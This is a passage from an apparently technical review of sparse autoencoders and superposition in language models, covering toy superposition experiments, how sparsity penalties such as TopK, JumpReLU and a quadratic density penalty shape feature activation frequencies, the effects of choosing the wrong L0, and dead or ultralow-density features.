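| 0% | The two most important, at right angles | 100% |
| 80% | The four most important, as two pairs of opposite directions | 26% |
| 90% | All five, as a pentagon | 8% |

Input features quickly become less likely to be active together as they become rarer. If each of five features is independently active on 5% of inputs, none is active on $0.95^5$, or about 77%, of inputs. Exactly one is active on $5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^4$, or about 20%, and two or more are active on only about 2%.

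Collisions matter because the ReLU cannot correct the errors they cause. Suppose two input features have the directions +1 and −1 along a single dimension. If the first has the value 0.6 and the second is zero, $h$ is 0.6 and the network computes 0.6 and −0.6 before the ReLU. The ReLU turns the −0.6 into zero, so both outputs are right. If the values are 0.6 and 0.4, $h$ is 0.2 and the network outputs 0.2 and 0, which are both wrong.

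The pentagon is a little worse because its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. An input feature with the value 1 therefore adds about 0.31 to the readings of its two neighbours and −0.81 to the other two. The ReLU removes the negative readings. A negative bias can remove the 0.31 as well, but it also reduces the reading of the active feature.

Without the ReLU, the networks store only the two most important input features at every level of sparsity, because negative readings are no longer set to zero and count as errors. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate the difference for two on-off input features in one dimension. A linear readout recovers half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, it recovers a share of $1 - p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the density, which is about 95% at a density of 5%.

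Elhage and colleagues also studied this case of two features and one dimension to see how one arrangement changes to another. They fixed the importance of one input feature at 1, varied the other's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the density of both from 100% down to 1%. The model either ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition or gave it the whole dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which they call a phase change.

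A simplified calculation shows where the boundaries come from. Let both input features be on-off with density $p$, and let the second have importance $I$. Storing them as opposites causes errors only when both are on, for an expected loss of $p^2(1+I)$. Ignoring the second and always returning zero for it costs $pI$, and ignoring the first costs $p$. Superposition is therefore best when

$$p < \frac{\min(I, 1)}{1 + I}$$

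The limit is 50% when the two input features are equally important, and about 9% when one is ten times as important as the other. At a density of 5% and equal importance, superposition has a loss of 0.005, compared with 0.05 for ignoring one of the features. The best arrangement switches abruptly at the limit because the losses of two quite different solutions cross there.

In a real layer, each token activates many features, so some interference is unavoidable, but the large number of dimensions keeps it tolerable. As Shi and colleagues explain, directions spread evenly through $m$ dimensions have squared overlaps that average $1/m$. If $k$ features with random directions are active at strength 1, their combined interference with an inactive feature is typically about $\sqrt{k/m}$. With 100 of 16,384 features active in a layer of 2,304 dimensions, that is about 0.2, small enough for a threshold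 to remove. If all 16,384 were active, it would be about 2.7, which would drown out a signal of strength 1.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. One simplification is that all their input features are equally sparse. Jain repeated the five-feature experiment with unequal sparsities in *Effects of Non-Uniform Sparsity on Superposition in Toy Models* (2024), and the network never stored all five features. When the features were equally important, it dropped the densest ones.

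Jain found that result puzzling, but it fits the collision argument. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a frequent feature collides with others on more inputs, so the same overlap causes more error. A reader of Jain's post suggested instead that the bias can stand in for an input feature that is nearly always active. This probably contributes, but it can't be the whole explanation. If the bias supplies the average value, dropping an input feature of density $p$ leaves an error of $p/3 - p^2/4$, which is 0.083 at a density of 100% and 0.031 at 10%. Dropping the dense feature still leaves more error, so the network must gain something by not storing it.

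*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the experiment with 20 dimensions and up to 160 input features. Superposition became dominant at lower sparsity when there were more input features per dimension. With 20 input features, each could have had its own dimension, yet at 99% sparsity about 82% of them appeared to be in superposition. Each feature occurred in so few training batches that the network had not finished separating them. Some apparent superposition of rare concepts may therefore result from unfinished training.

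### Recovering them should produce rarely active features

An activation vector can be split into features in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues stress that we can find the right split only because it is sparse.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give this step a mathematical basis. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most $K$ of $M$ concept directions, the directions are distinct enough for the concepts to be recovered from the vector, and the inputs cover enough combinations of concepts. Then no other dictionary can describe all the vectors with fewer than $K$ features each, and any dictionary with fewer than $M$ features needs at least $2K$ features for some vectors.

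One example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree" for it. The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own, which takes "sidewalktree" and a second word to remove the sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are more efficient for describing varied scenes.

The theorem assumes that a sparse set of concepts exists, so it can't be evidence for one. But Peng and colleagues also tested the theory's predictions on two text-embedding models, which turn whole texts into vectors. One prediction is that autoencoders of different sizes should find many of the same concepts if those concepts are real. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had matches in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 features.

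Some concepts may span more than one direction. Shi and colleagues describe evidence that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles. A sparse dictionary can only approximate a curved arrangement by cutting it into pieces. Each piece would be active on a small part of the circle, so it would look like a separate rare concept even if the network treats the circle as one object. Researchers disagree about whether it does, because a circle can also arise when a network compresses several related concepts that each have a single direction.

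A second difficulty is that autoencoders are worst at recovering the rarest concepts. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that an autoencoder with too few features will learn the most common concepts first. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias even when the autoencoder had enough features. They built artificial vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with densities from about 0.0003% to 6%, and trained autoencoders with 3,200 features and the correct average L0 of 20.

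The autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An autoencoder can reconstruct the vectors fairly well without finding the rarer directions because the densities vary so much. In this distribution, the most frequent 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activations.

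### Inferring a real concept from rare activity

A feature's rarity is evidence that it captures a real concept only if spurious features tend to be active more often, even if nearly all real concepts are rare. Sparse autoencoders largely remove that difference, because the sparsity constraint applies to every feature. If TopK allows 100 of 16,384 features to be active on each input, the average feature is active on 0.6% of inputs, whatever the activation vectors contain.

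In a simpler version of the artificial test, Korznikov and colleagues gave all 3,200 directions a density of 0.625%. The autoencoders again had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so the average learned feature was active exactly as often as a true one. BatchTopK, a design that limits the average number of active features across a batch of inputs, learned close matches for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions, while TopK recovered 99.9%. The densities alone would not have shown which autoencoder had succeeded.

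A rare feature can also have several unrelated meanings. In the one-neuron example of Bricken and colleagues, the loss falls from about 0.82 to 0.69 when the neuron responds to two of four mutually exclusive properties instead of one. The loss is $\ln 4$ minus the entropy of the neuron's on-off state, which is the information that state carries. The entropy is 0.56 if the neuron is on for a quarter of inputs and 0.69 if it is on for half. Training therefore favors a neuron that is active more often, which requires it to respond to a second property. This is still the case when only one neuron in the layer can be active at a time.

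Bricken and colleagues reply that the problem arises from the cross-entropy loss used to train language models, while their autoencoder minimises squared error. Applying squared error to the same example partly supports this. A neuron that responds to one property has no error on a quarter of inputs and an error of 2/3 on the rest, for an average of 1/2. A neuron that responds to two has an error of 1/2 on every input. Because the averages are equal, squared error gives no incentive to mix meanings or to separate them. An incentive to separate them appears only when the properties differ. If one of the four occurs on 40% of inputs and the others on 20% each, a neuron for the common property alone has an average error of 0.40, compared with 0.47 for one that also responds to a second property.

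Another test of the inference is to look for rare, describable features in a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders, with 32 features active per token, on Pythia, a family of open language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used the description to judge whether marked tokens had activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones.

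Random networks could produce rarely active features because language is already sparse. Suppose an input vector is $Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are concept directions and $z$ lists the concepts' strengths, most of which are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $WDz$, which changes the directions but leaves the sparse list $z$ the same. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect explains the results.

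The features differed, though. In random networks, each feature tended to activate most strongly on one token or a few, while in trained networks the strongest activations became more varied in later layers. A single-token feature in a random network corresponds to something real in the text, but it isn't evidence of anything the network has learned.

Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite test, using trained language models and randomising part of the autoencoder. One baseline froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder's templates, so that training could adjust only each feature's threshold and the decoder. A third let the decoder's directions move slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. With 160 of 73,728 features active on an average token, the average density was 0.2% for trained and random versions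 alike. The best baseline came close to the fully trained autoencoder on three common tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Best random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These figures somewhat overstate the baselines' performance, because different baselines did best on different tests. The 0.73 comes from the version whose directions could move. With a fully frozen decoder, the editing score was about 0.55, and the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.57. Across several layers and models, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests and do not conclude that sparse autoencoders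 fail to learn anything meaningful.

Tests with a known right answer distinguish trained models and autoencoders from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a study of models trained on chess games, where the researchers knew the state of the board at every move. On a measure of how well individual features identify properties of the board, autoencoders scored 0.48 for a trained model and 0.11 for a random one. When the researchers used precise features to reconstruct the board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. In another study, researchers edited a few features to try to change which of two people named in a sentence a model would mention next. An autoencoder with a frozen random decoder did much worse at this than trained ones.

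## How the sparsity constraint in training shapes activation frequency

An autoencoder with random directions can have the same average density as a trained one because average density depends only on L0 and the dictionary size. The sparsity constraint usually affects this average much more than it affects how activity is divided among the features, and that division determines whether a particular feature is active on half of all tokens or on one in a million.

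### Average L0 is the sum of the densities

For a table of activations with $N$ inputs as rows and $M$ features as columns, averaging L0 over the inputs gives

$$\overline{L_0} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[a_i(x_n) > 0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a_i(x_n) > 0]\right) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} D_i$$

The middle step only changes the order of addition, from row by row to column by column. Average L0 is therefore the sum of all the densities, and dividing by $M$ gives the mean density:

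$$\overline{D} = \frac{\overline{L_0}}{M}$$

A dictionary of 16,384 features with an average L0 of 64 has a mean density of 64/16,384, or 0.39%, whatever its features detect. If twenty of the features have a density of 50%, they account for 20 × 0.5 = 10 of the 64 features active on an average token. The other 16,364 features account for the remaining 54, so their mean density is 0.33%.

The identity also limits how many features can be dense. A feature active on more than 10% of tokens adds more than 0.1 to the sum, so an L0 of 64 allows fewer than 640 such features, or about 4% of this dictionary. When L0 is large compared with the dictionary, dense features are unavoidable. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one autoencoder with 2,048 features and an L0 of 512. Its features therefore have a mean density of 25%, and they report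 that many are extremely dense.

Mean density gives almost no information about the language model. For several layers of Google's Gemma 3 models, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers autoencoders with about 16,000 to one million features and target L0 values from 10 to 150. At those targets, the mean density for the same layer of the same model ranges from about 0.001% to 0.9%.

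The mean also includes dead features, which add nothing to the sum. *ClasSAE* (2026) compares several designs at an L0 of about 380. The share of features active on at least one validation sample was 71% for BatchTopK, 58% for JumpReLU, 46% for TopK and 38% for Matryoshka, a design with nested dictionaries. If the dictionaries are the same size, the average live feature is active almost twice as often in the Matryoshka autoencoder as in the BatchTopK one.

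### What each constraint controls

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* that designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The table includes the methods in common use now and two older ones.

| Constraint | What it limits | Resulting average L0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | Total strength of the activations | Depends on the coefficient λ |
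| L0 penalty with JumpReLU | Number of activations | Depends on the coefficient λ |
| TopK | Active features on each input | K |
| BatchTopK | Active features in a whole batch | K |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty | Each feature's average activation | About the target times the dictionary size, for on-off features |
| Winner-take-all | Each feature's activations in a batch | The chosen share times the dictionary size |

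An L1 penalty sets weak activations to zero, as intended, but it also lowers all the others, a side effect called shrinkage. Suppose a feature's direction has length one and its concept is present with strength $c$. If the autoencoder gives the feature an activation of $a$, the loss is $(c-a)^2 + \lambda a$, which is lowest at $a = c - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $c$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a strength of 3 becomes an activation of 2.5, and a strength of 0.4 becomes zero. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* notes that activations therefore systematically underestimate how strongly a concept is present.

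L1 affects density indirectly. A feature's average share of the penalty is λ times its density times its mean activation when active. A feature active on 50% of tokens at an average strength of 0.1 therefore incurs the same penalty as one active on 5% of tokens at a strength of 1. This means a frequent feature can incur a small penalty if its activations are weak. Researchers also have to use trial and error to find the λ that produces a given L0.

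Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed the biases of L1 with a design that separates the decision to activate a feature from the estimate of its strength. An L0 penalty goes further and replaces the sum of the activations with their number:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

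Every activation now adds λ to the loss, however strong it is. In the single-feature example, activating the feature at full strength removes an error of $c^2$, so it lowers the loss whenever $c^2$ exceeds λ. A smaller activation incurs the same penalty, so there is no shrinkage.

A count of active features is hard to train on because a tiny change in a JumpReLU cutoff usually changes no activations. The slope of the penalty is then zero, so it doesn't indicate how to adjust the cutoff. McDougall and colleagues solve this with a straight-through estimator, which substitutes an artificial slope calculated from scores close to the cutoff.

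Some penalties fall between L1 and L0. Anthropic's version of JumpReLU training, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use, multiplies each activation by a constant and applies the tanh function, which levels off at 1. With their constant of 4 and a direction of length one, an activation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.38λ, while activations of 1 and 10 each add about λ. Weak activations are penalized less than strong ones, as under L1, but strong activations all receive nearly the same penalty, as under L0.

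TopK needs no penalty, so its loss contains only the reconstruction error. Gao and colleagues list direct control of L0 and the absence of shrinkage among its advantages. In the *ClasSAE* comparison, TopK reached an L0 of exactly 380, BatchTopK 381 and JumpReLU 383.

With BatchTopK, some tokens can have more active features than others. Suppose K is 2 and a batch has two tokens. The first has scores of 5, 4 and 3, and the second has scores of 1 and 0.5. TopK keeps 5 and 4 on the first token and 1 and 0.5 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores in the batch, which are 5, 4, 3 and 1. The average is still two active features per token, but the first token has three and the second has one.

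None of these constraints contains a target for an individual feature. Older sparse autoencoders often did. *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) describes a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares each feature's average activation $\hat\rho_j$ with a single target ρ and adds up the results:

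$$\sum_j \left[\rho \ln\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right]$$

The penalty is zero if a feature's average activation equals the target, and it rises on both sides. For an on-off feature, the average activation is the density. With a target of 5%, the penalty is 0.09 for a feature with a density of 20%, and 0.14 for one with a density of 0.13%, the frequency of Arabic script in the data of Bricken and colleagues. The penalty would therefore be larger for an accurate detector of Arabic script than for a feature active on a fifth of all tokens. For features with graded activations, the penalty doesn't guarantee sparsity, because a feature whose activation is always 0.05 meets the target exactly.

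Winner-take-all autoencoders, which Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey introduced in 2015, impose equal frequencies directly. During training, they keep each feature's largest activations in a batch, up to a fixed share of the inputs, and set the rest to zero. With a 5% share, every feature is active on 5% of the training inputs. TopK instead keeps the largest activations for each input. If 0.13% of tokens are in Arabic script, a winner-take-all feature active on all of them would still have to be active on many others, and only 2.6% of its activations (0.13/5) would be on Arabic script.

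Assuming that features activate equally often may be reasonable for small image patches, where edges at different angles are about equally common. It is clearly wrong for language, where the base rates of concepts differ by many powers of ten. The newer constraints avoid this assumption, but under them only the reconstruction error determines how activity is divided among features.

### The same L0 with different densities

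In a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues show what this freedom means for an L0 penalty. Let $\hat\omega_i$ be the density of feature $i$ in one training batch. By the identity above, the average penalty over the batch is

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat\omega_i = \lambda M \,\overline{\omega}$$

where $\overline{\omega}$ is the mean density. The penalty is proportional to the mean, so the spread makes no difference. For example, three dictionaries of 16,384 features could all have an L0 of 64:

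- Every feature has a density of 0.39%.
- Twenty features have a density of 50%, and the rest average 0.33%.
- Sixty-four features are active on every token, and the rest are dead.

All three have a penalty of 64λ, so which one training approaches depends on how well each reconstructs the activation vectors. A feature can be active on half of all tokens if each activation lowers the error by more than λ, because the penalty per activation stays the same however often the feature is active. Similarly, in TopK, a dense feature takes one of the K places on each token where it is active, regardless of how many other tokens it is active on.

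Smith and colleagues report that both JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders learn features that are active on more than 10% of tokens, and that these often seem uninterpretable. An L1 penalty might prevent them, since it increases with how strongly and how often a feature activates. One of the developers of JumpReLU autoencoders guessed that it would, in the discussion under *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes*, but the team had not checked. The developer recalled that replacing the L0 penalty with L1 gave worse reconstruction for a given L0.

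### A penalty on frequent features

To discourage dense features, Smith and colleagues added a term that grows with the square of the density:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat\omega_i\left(1 + \frac{\hat\omega_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The constant $\omega_0$ sets the density at which the additional term equals the original one. The penalty is nearly the ordinary L0 penalty at densities far below $\omega_0$, but at densities far above it, doubling a feature's density roughly quadruples its penalty.

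One feature active on 50% of tokens adds 0.5 to the average L0, as do fifty features that are each active on 1%, so the ordinary penalty is 0.5λ in both cases. With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the density-dependent penalty is 0.5λ × (1 + 5) = 3λ for the single feature and 50 × 0.01λ × (1 + 0.1) = 0.55λ for the fifty together. The difference is even larger for an additional activation, which adds λ(1 + 2ω/ω₀) to the penalty. It has to reduce the error by 11λ to be worthwhile at a density of 50%, compared with 1.2λ at a density of 1%.

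For the three example dictionaries, the total penalties are:

| Dictionary | L0 penalty | Quadratic, ω₀ = 0.1 | Quadratic, ω₀ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features at 0.39% | 64λ | 66.5λ | 89λ |
| Twenty at 50%, the rest at 0.33% | 64λ | 116λ | 582λ |
| 64 always active, the rest dead | 64λ | 704λ | 6,464λ |

A simpler penalty would use only the squared densities. Smith and colleagues rejected this because it penalizes rare activations too little. At a fixed L0, the sum of squares is lowest when all densities are equal, so the penalty would discourage both rare and frequent features, much as the Kullback–Leibler penalty does. Keeping the ordinary L0 term ensures that every activation adds at least λ to the penalty.

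They tested the penalty on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features and was trained from scratch on instruction-tuning data. They tried $\omega_0$ values of 0.1 and 0.01 and compared the results with ordinary JumpReLU, Gated and TopK autoencoders.

The penalty largely eliminated features active more than 10% of the time. The rest of the density histogram kept about the same shape, particularly with $\omega_0 = 0.1$. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU at the same L0, as expected, since training now has an additional goal. It still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders, so dense features are not essential for good reconstruction, at least on this layer.

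### Weighting interpretability by frequency

Smith and colleagues used automated interpretability scores to test whether the remaining features were easier to understand. As in Heap and colleagues' experiments, a language model describes each feature and then makes predictions from the description. Here it predicts how strongly other passages activate the feature, and the score is the rank correlation between the predicted and true activations.

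Researchers usually average such scores over features, giving each one equal weight. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case where this average is misleading. Suppose a layer has $N$ dimensions and the autoencoder has many more than $N$ features. $N$ uninterpretable features could reconstruct the activation vectors completely, while each of the others detects one specific pair of adjacent tokens. The average score would be excellent because nearly all features are easy to explain, even though the uninterpretable ones do all the reconstruction.

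Their alternative is to weight each feature's score $s_i$ by its density:

$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{\sum_i D_i s_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

The denominator is the average L0, so this is the average score per activation instead of per feature. In the dictionary with twenty features active 50% of the time, suppose those twenty score 0.1 and the others score 0.8. The ordinary average is 0.799, so the dense features barely affect it. The weighted average is (10 × 0.1 + 54 × 0.8)/64, or 0.69.

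With equal weights, the experiment showed no clear pattern, though Gated and TopK autoencoders scored slightly better than the JumpReLU variants. With frequency weights, scores fell as L0 increased for nearly all designs, and the quadratic penalty tended to do better than ordinary JumpReLU. Gated autoencoders seemed best at low L0. Above a certain L0, however, autoencoders with the quadratic penalty became more interpretable as L0 rose, and Smith and colleagues could not explain why.

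They also compared features of different densities within the same autoencoder. More frequent features had lower scores at every L0, but the quadratic variant still had some features that were both frequent and interpretable.

Smith and colleagues were unsure whether the new penalty is an improvement, and they had not tested it on practical tasks such as steering a model's behaviour. They worried that training might simply split each frequent feature into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret, "effectively sweeping the problem under the rug". It is also unclear whether researchers should remove dense features at all, since *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* argues that they are meaningful.

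The higher weighted scores suggest that at least some of the new features are easier to explain, because splitting a feature into pieces that are equally hard to explain can't raise the weighted score at a fixed L0. For example, a feature with a density of 50% and a score of 0.1 contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the weighted sum. If it splits into fifty features with densities of 1% and the same score, together they also contribute 50 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.05. Even if the new features are easier to explain, they may not be closer to what the model represents, because an explanation can correctly list the words that activate one piece without revealing what the pieces have in common.

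A reader of the update similarly objected that dense features might be directions within a multidimensional space that the model uses all the time. Splitting them could then improve interpretability scores while moving further from the model's own features. The reader also found the penalty ad hoc, because ordinary sparsity penalties at least relate to description length, the amount of information needed to specify an activation vector.

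Uneven densities give a shorter description length, so by this standard the quadratic penalty pushes densities in the wrong direction. If features are active independently, recording which ones are active on a token takes an average of about 604 bits for the dictionary whose features all have a density of 0.39%, about 543 bits for the one with twenty dense features, and none for the one with 64 features that are always active. All three also require recording an average of 64 activation strengths per token.

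The researchers accepted that something pathological might well be happening, and said they were sharing an idea, not recommending a better method. They disagreed that an ad hoc training procedure is a problem, provided the evaluation measures the right thing, but the reader doubted that automated interpretability scores measure it.

Google DeepMind has since used a version of the penalty in a public release, *Gemma Scope 2*. The main sparsity penalty there grows with the square of L0's distance from a target value, and a secondary penalty acts on high-frequency features. With an aggressive version of this secondary penalty, McDougall and colleagues eliminated all features with densities above 10%, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Among the remaining features, more frequent ones still had slightly lower interpretability scores.

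The release also uses Matryoshka training, which affects densities differently. The first features in the dictionary have to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, then a larger group that includes them has to do the same, and so on. This favors placing the most widely useful features first. McDougall and colleagues found that early features had significantly higher densities than later ones, although the order was not strict.

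A density histogram from *Gemma Scope 2* therefore reflects the text, the model, and a training setup that favors frequent early features and penalizes very frequent ones. The absence of dense features in it isn't evidence that Gemma 3 lacks concepts present on most tokens. Anyone comparing it with the original Gemma Scope histograms has to account for the change in training before attributing a difference to the newer models.

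### Training with the wrong L0

Researchers who choose the mean density can set it too high or too low. Each concept has its own density, and these densities add up to the average number of concepts present on an input. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this number the true L0 and study what happens when an autoencoder's L0 differs from it.

Their first artificial dataset has five concepts at right angles, each present on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. The first concept tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. When they set L0 to 1.8 and started training from that correct solution, the features for the other four concepts each acquired a component of the first concept's direction. When the correlation was negative, the component was negative.

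A small calculation shows why training produces such mixtures. Suppose concepts A and B both have a strength of 1, B is present on half of the inputs that contain A, and only one feature may be active. If that feature represents only A, the squared error is 1 when B is present and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. If the feature represents A plus half of B, the squared error is always 0.25. The mixed feature therefore has a lower average error, although it is never exactly right. If a second feature may be active, separate features for A and B have no error, so mixing no longer reduces it.

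The larger test used 50 concepts in a space of 100 dimensions, with some concepts more frequent than others and random correlations between them. The true L0 was 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 50 features at three values of L0:

| L0 | Mean density | What the autoencoder learned |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | Every feature mixed several concepts, and those for frequent concepts were the worst |
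| 11 | 22% | All concepts correctly |
| 18 | 36% | Many concepts correctly, while other features mixed several |

At an L0 of 5, the average feature is active less than half as often as the average concept, so its density is a poor estimate of any concept's base rate. These features were rarer than the features at the correct L0 but also less specific, so their lower frequency is not a sign of greater specificity.

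When L0 is set below its true value, an autoencoder that mixes features can have lower reconstruction error than one with the correct features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built an autoencoder with the 50 correct directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained autoencoder with mixed features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained versions explained more than twice as much of the variance as the correct one. Researchers often compare designs by plotting reconstruction against L0, and the correct dictionary would rank last in such a plot below the true L0.

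Starting training with too low an L0 also causes errors that persist after the L0 is raised. When training began with an L0 of 20 and gradually lowered it to 11, the autoencoder still learned the correct features. When training began with an L0 of 2 and raised it to 11, many features remained wrong.

Nobody knows the true L0 outside artificial data, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that can be measured without knowing it. They project the activation vectors of $b$ inputs onto the directions of $h$ features, then sort the resulting $bh$ projections from largest to smallest. Their projection score $s_n$ is the projection in position $n \times b$, for some $n$ well above any plausible L0.

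For 1,000 inputs from the dataset with 50 concepts, there are 50,000 projections. If the features are correct, about 11,000 of these are large and the rest are close to zero. With $n = 18$, the score is the 18,000th largest projection, so it is close to zero. If features mix concepts, many inactive features also have sizeable projections, and the score rises. In the artificial data, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11 for both $n = 12$ and $n = 18$. The average similarity between pairs of feature directions was also lowest there.

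Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 features on two language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens for each autoencoder. As an independent check, they measured how well a handful of features predicted labelled concepts on a benchmark of more than 100 tasks. For layer 7 of the Llama model, the projection score had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of the Gemma model, it was high at low L0 and then nearly flat, with its lowest point in the flat region. In both cases, the score rose steeply as L0 fell below about 200, and predictions were best near that L0.

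At layer 12 of the Gemma model, the best L0 was about 200 to 250, or a mean density of 0.6% to 0.8%. Most public autoencoders that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso surveyed have an L0 below 100. They conclude that the usual L0 is too low, which would mean that the average feature in these autoencoders is active too rarely for the dictionary's size. Their evidence covers only three layers of two small models, and the best L0 could be different elsewhere.

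The artificial data are also much denser than language-model features usually are, with a mean density of 22%, and are built on the assumption that every concept is a single direction. Larger artificial tests now exist, such as *SynthSAEBench* (2026). When *SynthSAEBench* multiplied all its concepts' densities and the autoencoders' L0 by the same factor, the ranking of designs stayed broadly the same, with Matryoshka autoencoders producing the best features and a design called Matching Pursuit the best reconstructions.

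Gao and colleagues found that the best L0 depends on the test. On GPT-2 small, single features predicted known concepts better as L0 rose, then worse, which supports an intermediate optimum. But explanations based on token patterns worked less well at higher L0. The frequency-weighted scores from Smith and colleagues also mostly fell as L0 rose, while McDougall and colleagues saw no significant effect on interpretability in Gemma 3 1B. An autoencoder with easily explained features can therefore have a lower L0 than one that best predicts known concepts.

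Chanin and Garriga-Alonso presented the work at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, a separate audit by Chanin, gives a reason for caution about choosing L0 from benchmark results. It found that two of the measures in SAEBench, the most widely used benchmark for sparse autoencoders, should not be used, and that the others vary more between repeated runs than researchers had assumed. The audit doesn't directly undermine the L0 experiments, which used a different benchmark and three repetitions at each L0 for the first two layers.

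A single L0 may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750 on the Gemma model's layer 12, most projections were closer to zero than at 200, but a separate group was very large. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some features were active too often at this setting while others were active too rarely. BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all features after training, whereas JumpReLU learns a separate cutoff for each. This may be why JumpReLU autoencoders predicted labelled concepts much better than BatchTopK ones at high L0.

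JumpReLU also made L0 easier to choose on the artificial data, where a wide range of penalty coefficients led to an L0 close to 11. The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes training one autoencoder with a low-L0 loss and a high-L0 loss at the same time. With the right balance between the two losses, the autoencoder recovered the true features of an artificial dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training to minimise the projection score. This worked very well on artificial data but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

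## Features that never or almost never activate

Some features in a trained autoencoder almost never activate, whatever L0 researchers choose. If a feature activates at most once in a sample of 10 million tokens, it may be permanently silent, meaning that no realistic text would activate it. It may also be a leftover of training that occasionally activates without detecting anything in particular, or it may detect a real but very rare concept, such as a script that appears in a handful of documents. A sample of this size is too small to distinguish these three cases.

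### How "dead" depends on the window

Researchers call a feature dead if it was not active over some number of inputs, and that number varies widely between papers. The two windows described earlier, 100,000 tokens for He and colleagues and 12,500 training steps (102 million tokens) for Bricken and colleagues, differ by a factor of about a thousand. Gao and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) both use 10 million tokens. Other papers give only a number of training steps, which is hard to compare without the batch size. For example, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats a unit as dead after 100 steps without activity for GPT-2 and after 1,000 for Mistral, a larger language model.

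The table gives the chance that a feature shows no activations in three of these windows, assuming independent tokens.

| True density | 100,000 tokens | 10 million tokens | 102 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 37% | about 0 | about 0 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 90% | 0.005% | about 0 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 99% | 37% | 0.004% |

A feature that detects something occurring once in 10 million tokens would nearly always count as dead in the shortest window but almost never in the longest. Real activations cluster in documents, so long gaps between them are more common than the average rate suggests.

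### The ultralow-density cluster

Bricken and colleagues plotted histograms of the logarithms of their features' densities, and many had two peaks. In the example they describe, one peak was around $10^{-7}$ and the other around $10^{-5}$, and the second showed signs of splitting into peaks near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. They named the group that activates less often the "ultralow density cluster". Almost none of the features in this cluster were interpretable, while almost all the others were. They concluded that the cluster is probably an artifact of training the autoencoder and does not reflect anything in the language model.

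The finding about interpretability was an informal impression, and for features this rare it rests on few examples. In the 100 million tokens used for the displays, a feature with a density of $10^{-7}$ would activate about ten times. An obscure concept could be hard to recognise from so few examples.

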